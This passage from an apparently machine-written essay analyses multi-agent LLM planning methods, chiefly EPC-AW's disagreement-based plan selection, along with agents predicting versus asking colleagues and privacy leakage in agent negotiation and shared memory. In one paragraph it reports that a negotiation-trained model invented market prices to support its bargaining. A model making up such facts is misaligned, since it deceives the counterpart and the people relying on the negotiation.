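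The publisher's site gets 0.096 and the archive gets −0.007, so the rule sends the Executor back to the site that failed. It does this even though the actual scores average 2.33 for the site and 3.67 for the archive. The error arises because the Diagnoser's one-point deduction takes half off a score of 2 but only a quarter off a 4. The Planner's and Executor's scores for the bad plan therefore seem much higher than the scores they predict from the Diagnoser.

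Real role descriptions probably have less regular effects than this. The published results don't include the agents' scores, so readers can't tell from the paper how often such reversals happen.

### The case for the rule

Wang and colleagues start from the problem that a system choosing a plan can't check whether it will work, and an agent's own score depends on what that agent happens to remember. Asking another model to judge the plan doesn't solve this, because the judge may also be overconfident. Disagreement between agents with different information is one of the few warning signs available at that point, and the system can look for it without knowing the correct answer.

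They also argue that averaging the scores can hide disagreement. Suppose one plan gets 5, 5 and 1 and another gets 3, 3 and 4. The first has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.33, but the agent that gave it a 1 may remember something important. If the predictions are accurate, EPC-AW's rule would rank the second plan higher, at −0.007 against −0.196 for the first.

The tie between a unanimous 1 and a unanimous 5 may also matter less in practice than in theory. The Planner drafts all nine candidates for the same purpose, and a capable model probably produces few plans that every agent considers hopeless. If most candidates are decent, a rule that ignores how high the ratings are does less harm.

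These arguments support a preference for agreement, and the rule favors agreement when the predictions are accurate. When they are inaccurate, the rule picks the plan whose scores most exceed the predictions, which may not be the plan the agents agree on. To find stable evaluations, a rule could choose the plan whose actual scores vary least, since the system already has those scores.

### Results on six sets of questions

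EPC-AW improved the answers. Wang and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-Coder-30B on six sets of questions. Bamboogle, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and Musique require combining several facts, GAIA requires using tools and the web, and MedQA comes from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o judged whether the final answers were correct, and each figure is the average of three runs.

The researchers compared this system with three simpler ones. "No repair" drafts one plan at a time and carries it out. "Retry" asks the agent whether its new plan rests on a misjudgement and redrafts it if so. "Rollback" can return the whole system to an earlier step.

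| Question set | Questions | No repair | Retry | Rollback | EPC-AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 48.27% | 51.47% | 52.27% | 58.13% |
| 2Wiki | 200 | 39.00% | 42.83% | 44.83% | 51.83% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 48.33% | 51.33% | 56.33% | 61.00% |
| Musique | 200 | 9.33% | 10.67% | 14.00% | 17.33% |
| GAIA | 127 | 7.09% | 9.17% | 10.76% | 15.22% |
| MedQA | 300 | 67.11% | 71.00% | 71.56% | 74.11% |

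EPC-AW came first on every set. It averaged 9.75 percentage points more than the system without repair and 4.64 more than Rollback. With two other models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, it scored about 11 points higher than the system without repair on the four sets tested. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on one model or one kind of question. Part of it may come from extra computation, since EPC-AW drafts nine plans where the system without repair drafts one. The researchers also had to rebuild Retry and Rollback from published descriptions because the original code wasn't available.

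### Where the improvement came from

EPC-AW differs from the simpler systems in its selection rule and in its use of lessons that the Diagnoser writes for the Planner. Wang and colleagues call these lessons epistemic constraints. The Diagnoser writes one whenever the rule selects a plan other than the Planner's first choice.

Wang and colleagues tested versions with parts removed on four of the question sets. They also tried replacing the rule with the average of the three agents' actual scores. (That version probably kept the lessons, because the paper compares it with the results of the full system.)

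| Version | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection rule, no lessons | 45.87% | 40.00% | 51.33% | 10.24% | 36.9% |
| Selection rule only | 46.67% | 36.83% | 49.00% | 10.24% | 35.7% |
| Average of actual scores, with lessons | 56.27% | 52.33% | 50.67% | 11.55% | 42.7% |
| Selection rule and lessons | 58.13% | 51.83% | 61.00% | 15.22% | 46.5% |

On its own, the selection rule raised accuracy on Bamboogle by the equivalent of one question, made no difference on GAIA and lowered it on the other two sets. Adding the lessons then raised average accuracy by almost 11 points.

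Wang and colleagues explain that the rule alone makes the system too cautious, which hurts on questions that need a lot of searching, and that the lessons turn this caution into useful guidance. That may be right, but a rule that picked plans almost arbitrarily could produce the same pattern. Such a rule would do little good by itself, and with nine candidates it would often disagree with the Planner, prompting the Diagnoser to write many lessons.

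The lessons could be useful however the system chose the plan. In one run, the Planner kept searching for a complete list of whistleblowers at Theranos, a blood-testing company, and their connections to senior government officials. No source had such a list. The system learned to change the goal to something the available evidence could support, and it completed the task by looking for confirmed whistleblowers instead. This lesson came from the failed searches and didn't depend on the rule used to pick the plan.

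The best evidence for the rule itself is the comparison with average scores. The rule beat averaging by 10.33 points on HotpotQA (about ten questions out of 100) and by 3.67 on GAIA (about five out of 127), though the paper gives no margins of error. Wang and colleagues attribute these leads to stronger disagreement between the agents on these tasks. On 2Wiki, averaging was ahead by one question in 200.

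Even the lead on HotpotQA might come partly from the lessons. The average of the three scores includes the Planner's own, so it will often pick the plan the Planner scored highest, and then the Diagnoser writes nothing. EPC-AW's rule may choose a different plan more often and so produce more lessons. Testing a version that chose plans at random but kept the lessons would help separate the effect of the lessons from that of the selection rule.

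Another experiment varied the number of candidate plans. Accuracy rose as the number increased from one to nine, with the largest gain between one and three. This result doesn't separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the lessons either, because using a single candidate removes both. There is only one plan to choose, and since it is always the Planner's favourite, the system never writes a lesson.

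The paper doesn't report how accurate the predictions were, how often plans tied, or how many lessons each version wrote. Logs from runs like those Wang and colleagues have already done could provide all three. If most plans tied at or near zero, the rule hardly affected which plan was chosen. If the results varied widely, the logs would show whether the agents had agreed on the winning plans or underestimated their scores.

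## Improving the predictions and deciding when to ask instead

EPC-AW collects every agent's score and also has every colleague predict that score. A system with less time would do only one of these and would need a rule for choosing which.

Suppose an agent's prediction of a colleague's verdict is wrong with probability $q$, a wrong prediction costs $L$, and asking costs $c$. If the colleague's answer is reliable, asking pays when

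$$qL > c.$$

Suppose the Planner is about to spend 10 minutes preparing a plan, which will be wasted if the Diagnoser rejects it, and the Diagnoser takes 1 minute to answer a question. Then $L$ is 10 and $c$ is 1, so asking saves time on average when $q$ exceeds 0.1. If $q$ is 0.05, relying on the prediction wastes half a minute on average, which is less than the minute needed to ask. If $q$ is 0.3, it wastes 3 minutes on average, so asking saves 2 minutes.

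When a Planner wrongly expects a rejection, it drops a good plan and loses that plan's advantage over the next best one. This loss usually differs from the loss caused by wrongly expecting an acceptance, so the agent should apply the rule separately to predicted acceptances and predicted rejections, with its own $q$ and $L$ for each.

Answers can be unreliable too. The Diagnoser might approve a plan in outline but reject the finished version. If its answer is wrong with probability $q'$, asking is worthwhile only when $(q - q')L > c$. With $q'$ at 0.1, the threshold for $q$ in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Asking is also pointless if the Planner would go ahead regardless of the answer.

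The cost $c$ has more than one part. *GenCoord* (2026), a study of agents that coordinate physical work, measures both how much text the agents generate and how long they wait before they can use it. A short question to a busy colleague requires little text but a long wait.

### Where the error rate comes from

Basing $q$ on the predictor's own confidence can make the rule useless. In the negotiations of Li and colleagues, the model's stated confidence about its partner always fell between 0.35 and 0.65, and was almost the same for right and wrong answers. An agent that set $q$ to one minus this confidence would never get a value below 0.35, so with a threshold of 0.1 it would ask every time, however good its predictions were.

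*Value of Information* (2026) proposes a more elaborate calculation for agents that can question a person. The model lists the hidden facts that might matter and gives each a probability. For each possible question, which must have a fixed set of answers, it estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change those probabilities. This can help an agent choose between questions, but all the probabilities still come from the model.

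Measured errors are a better guide. The agent, or the software around it, can log each prediction and the verdict that followed, and should sort the entries by situation, as in this invented log of 100 predictions.

| Kind of plan | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents remember the same relevant facts | 80 | 2 | 0.025 |
| Only the predictor remembers a relevant failure | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
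| All plans | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |

The overall error rate is below 0.1, so an agent that used it would always predict, and would lose 80 minutes to its 8 errors. Always asking would take 100 minutes. If the agent predicted for the first kind of plan and asked about the second, it would lose 20 minutes to errors and spend 20 on questions. The Planner could do this because it knows which failures the Diagnoser has dropped. The Diagnoser couldn't sort its own log this way because it doesn't know which plans involve failures it has forgotten.

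A short log of correct predictions is weak evidence that an agent predicts reliably. An agent that is wrong one time in ten still has about a 35% chance of getting ten predictions in a row right, and that chance drops below 5% only for a run of 29 or more. An agent that stops asking also stops learning whether its predictions are right, so it should occasionally ask even when the rule favours predicting.

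### Reasons to predict anyway

If predicting takes resources $p$, asking is better when $qL > c - p$. Between agents in one system, asking and predicting may each take a single model call. Asking is then better unless the predictions are never wrong, so predicting needs a justification other than saving model calls.

One reason to predict a colleague's verdict instead of asking for it is that the colleague isn't available. It may belong to another company, or the verdict may come from a person who is asleep. There may also be too many plans to ask about, in which case the agent can use predictions to make a shortlist and ask only about the plans on it.

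Asking a question may also give something away. A buyer's agent that asks whether the seller would accept 90 reveals that it would consider 90. Models are also bad at limiting what they disclose. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) had agents negotiate 200 tasks in which private facts mattered to the outcome. GPT-5 revealed 35.1% of these facts, fully or in part. When its prompt listed the facts it must not reveal and the penalties for doing so, it still revealed 25.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed 56.0% without these instructions and 50.7% with them. These figures cover whole negotiations, and a single question in a fixed format would probably reveal less.

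The colleague may also have a reason to answer strategically. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to bargain, using a method called SocialRL. Before training, 52.7% of its messages as a buyer mentioned its private target price. After it had learned from example negotiations, only 1.0% did, and 29.6% cited market prices or comparable items. It had no access to market prices, so it made some of them up. A seller could have learned a lot by asking the buyer for its target price before training, but probably very little afterwards.

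Finally, the difference between a predicted verdict and the actual one can be useful, though the agent has to both predict and ask to find it. If the Planner expects a 2 from the Diagnoser and gets a 4, the two are probably working from different information, and the Planner can then mention the failed fetch.

### What happens when people are told to take another's perspective

If asking isn't possible, a natural remedy is to tell the predictor to imagine the other agent's position more carefully. *Perspective mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this instruction on people in 25 experiments. Participants tried, for example, to recognise emotions from faces, spot fake smiles, or predict a partner's preferences, and some were told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. In a separate survey, about two thirds of respondents expected this instruction to help.

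Across all the experiments, the instruction lowered accuracy slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It often made people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

Only the last experiment tested asking the other person. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how strongly the other would agree with each of 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's viewpoint. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

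| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error in points | How many they thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Took the partner's perspective | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

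Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. The researchers had chosen statements on which a person's opinions were unrelated to each other. Even people who asked about every statement got fewer than half exactly right, because their partners answered in words that they then had to turn into numbers. An agent can avoid this by asking for the score itself.

The last column is another reason to measure errors. On average, the predictors in Eyal and colleagues' experiment thought they had 13.7 answers right but had 6.2. They would have estimated $q$ at about 0.31 when it was 0.69, so unlike the models in the negotiations, they would have asked too rarely.

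### Whether this carries over to models

The finding applies to language models only if they consider the other agent's perspective about as well without being told to as they do when told. The people in the control groups were already trying to work out what someone else thought, but models often don't seem to do this unprompted. GPT-4, for example, did far better on false-belief questions once Wilf and colleagues made it list what a character knew.

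The two results are compatible. Eyal and colleagues point out that when researchers choose situations where two people's views are known to differ, anything that makes predictors rely less on their own view has to raise accuracy. False-belief tests consist entirely of such situations. The text of these tests also contains everything the model needs, so the model only has to ignore some of it.

Two more direct tests fit this explanation. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) reports that starting a model's answer with a sentence much like the instruction given to people improves its theory of mind, as measured by multiple-choice questions about characters in stories and conversations. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which nine models moved blocks for a director who couldn't see every block. Asking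 the models first which blocks the director could see raised the average share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. The 2026 paper suggests that the question may also change how a model reads the director's request, so the gain may not come only from better perspective-taking. In both studies, the model used only the information it was given and never asked the other party a question.

So an instruction of this kind might help the Executor, which remembers the failed fetch along with everything else and has to set it aside. It would help the Diagnoser much less, because the Diagnoser has no record of the failure and can't recover it by imagining the Planner's position. The Diagnoser is more like the couples, so the advice to ask probably applies to it too. Asking might work better between cooperative agents than it did between partners, because an agent can report its score on the scale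 the predictor needs. The closest evidence is o1-preview's success in MindGames once the format made asking an explicit option.

### Asking for the facts behind a verdict

Another agent's verdict can be less useful than the facts it rests on. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which type of connector the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If two types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the ordered and delivered types match. Neither agent learns anything from the other's estimate, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

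In a test with orders of this kind, a program combined the agents' probabilities using a Bayesian formula and got 44 of 60 cases right. A model given the agents' facts instead got all 60 right. Similarly, if the Planner asks the Diagnoser for its score and gets a 4, it can't tell whether the Diagnoser has forgotten the failed fetch or has learned that the site works again. The Planner would do better to ask what the Diagnoser remembers about the site.

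Asking also helps the other agent choose what to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and the other knew which entry it needed. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Two Qwen models got all 100 cases right when the agent that needed the entry asked first, and 74 right when the agent with the manual sent as much of it as would fit. But a compact code that fit the whole manual into one message did as well as asking.

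Neither asking a question nor receiving the full manual in compact form is enough by itself. Gemma-4-E4B left the needed entry out of its question in 32 of 50 cases, and it did no better when it asked (35 right) than when it didn't (37). Even with the complete text of a 1,024-entry manual in compact form, Qwen3.5-27B got 3 of 25 cases wrong until the researchers let it reason for longer.

### Sharing the relevant memory

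The Planner could also send the Diagnoser its record of the failed fetch without waiting for a question. This would remove the cause of the disagreement and change the verdict as well as the prediction. The Diagnoser would then presumably give the plan a 2, the better-informed score, but EPC-AW would lose some of the disagreement it relies on.

Sharing reduces privacy when the agents serve different people. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this with 265 workplace scenarios. They labelled each fact by who may see it and whether it should affect the task. In one arrangement, each user's agent could learn what others knew only through messages. In another, each agent also had a private memory and access to a shared one. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the ranges cover three strengths of privacy instruction.

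| | Messages only | With private and shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts gathered | baseline | 14.2 to 24.9 points higher |
| Restricted facts exposed to someone who shouldn't see them | 14.9% to 28.0% | 35.6% to 50.0% |

(A fact counts as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.)

Under the strictest instruction, the share of inappropriate facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% once the agents had memory. The agents were sending fewer messages because they could read the shared store, and the exposure had moved there, so checking only the messages would have missed it.

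In tests with a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never passed on personal details unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is busy at ten. A separate filter on the agent's output cut inappropriate disclosures from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of relevant facts gathered also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%.

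When a fetch fails, the designer can avoid relying on the model's judgement. The Diagnoser needs the name of the site the Planner tried and the fact that it returned nothing, but not the name of the client who wanted the report. A program could copy only the first two items into the shared record. This works for failures that follow a known pattern, but less well for memories in free text.

### Storing past mismatches

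The agent can also use the log that supplies $q$ to improve its predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the agent can store the plan, both scores and the likely reason, and look them up before its next prediction. Shapira and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted other agents' acceptances far better after seeing those agents' earlier games.

The reason is the most important part of an entry and the hardest to get right. Judged by its scores alone, a Diagnoser that has forgotten a failure could look lenient. An entry such as "the Diagnoser had no record of the failure" avoids this mistake, but the Planner has to ask before it can write one.

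Old mismatches improve predictions only if new plans resemble the old ones. The couples who discussed half the statements got no better at predicting the other half. Plans in one project usually have more in common than those statements did, so a lesson about the Diagnoser's memory rule could apply to many plans.

Such a log can also create a privacy problem. The agents in *MAGPIE* could record both what they observed and what they inferred about other agents' motives. A stored guess about why another agent rejected an offer may reveal something that agent never disclosed.

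### Hiding the predictor's own stake

The scaffolding might reduce the projection that Li and colleagues measured in negotiations by getting the prediction in a separate call, with the predictor's own preferences left out of the prompt. It would reveal those preferences only when the predictor has to choose an offer.

The remedy is plausible, but that study did not test it because every version of the questionnaire showed the reader a points table. Without a table, the reader might rely more on the transcript, or it might make up preferences of its own.

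Hiding the predictor's stake can also remove a useful clue. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming that their partner agreed with them. Hiding the stake therefore suits agents with opposed interests better than agents on the same team. It may also not work fully, because the predictor's own messages in the transcript may reveal the stake.

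### Training the predictor

Hua and colleagues prompted a 4-billion-parameter model to follow three steps on each turn: infer what the other side wants, choose an action, and predict how the other side will respond. They then trained it on examples of this reasoning written by GPT-5.2. The table shows the average scores in four negotiation games, where 1 is the best possible.

| Version of the model | Average score |
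|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.454 |
| Untrained, told to follow the three steps | 0.353 |
| Trained on examples of actions only | 0.500 |
| Trained on examples of all three steps | 0.546 |

Telling the untrained model to reason about the other side made it negotiate worse. Training on the same reasoning helped in all four games, and helped more than training on actions alone.

Before training, the model inferred the other side's preferences with an accuracy of 0.618 and predicted its next action correctly about 54% of the time. Training raised next-action accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, but raised preference accuracy only to between 0.63 and 0.71. The trained versions that predicted the next action better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little relationship with negotiation results.

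This is encouraging for verdict prediction, because the other side's next action is often to accept or reject the offer. It also makes sense that predicting the response to a particular offer matters more than knowing the other side's general preferences. But the paper gives no figure for either correlation. Accuracy about preferences also varied much less between versions, which makes any relationship with the results harder to detect. And a version that learned more from GPT-5.2's examples could have become better at both predicting and bargaining without one causing the other.

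Training costs more than the other remedies and is possible only if the designer can change the model's weights. Training an agent on verdicts would also require many real verdicts, which the designer would first have to ask for. The benefits may not extend to other tasks. When Hua and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to schedule meetings, its score in that game rose from 0.301 to 0.540, but its score in haggling over prices fell from 0.318 to 0.167.
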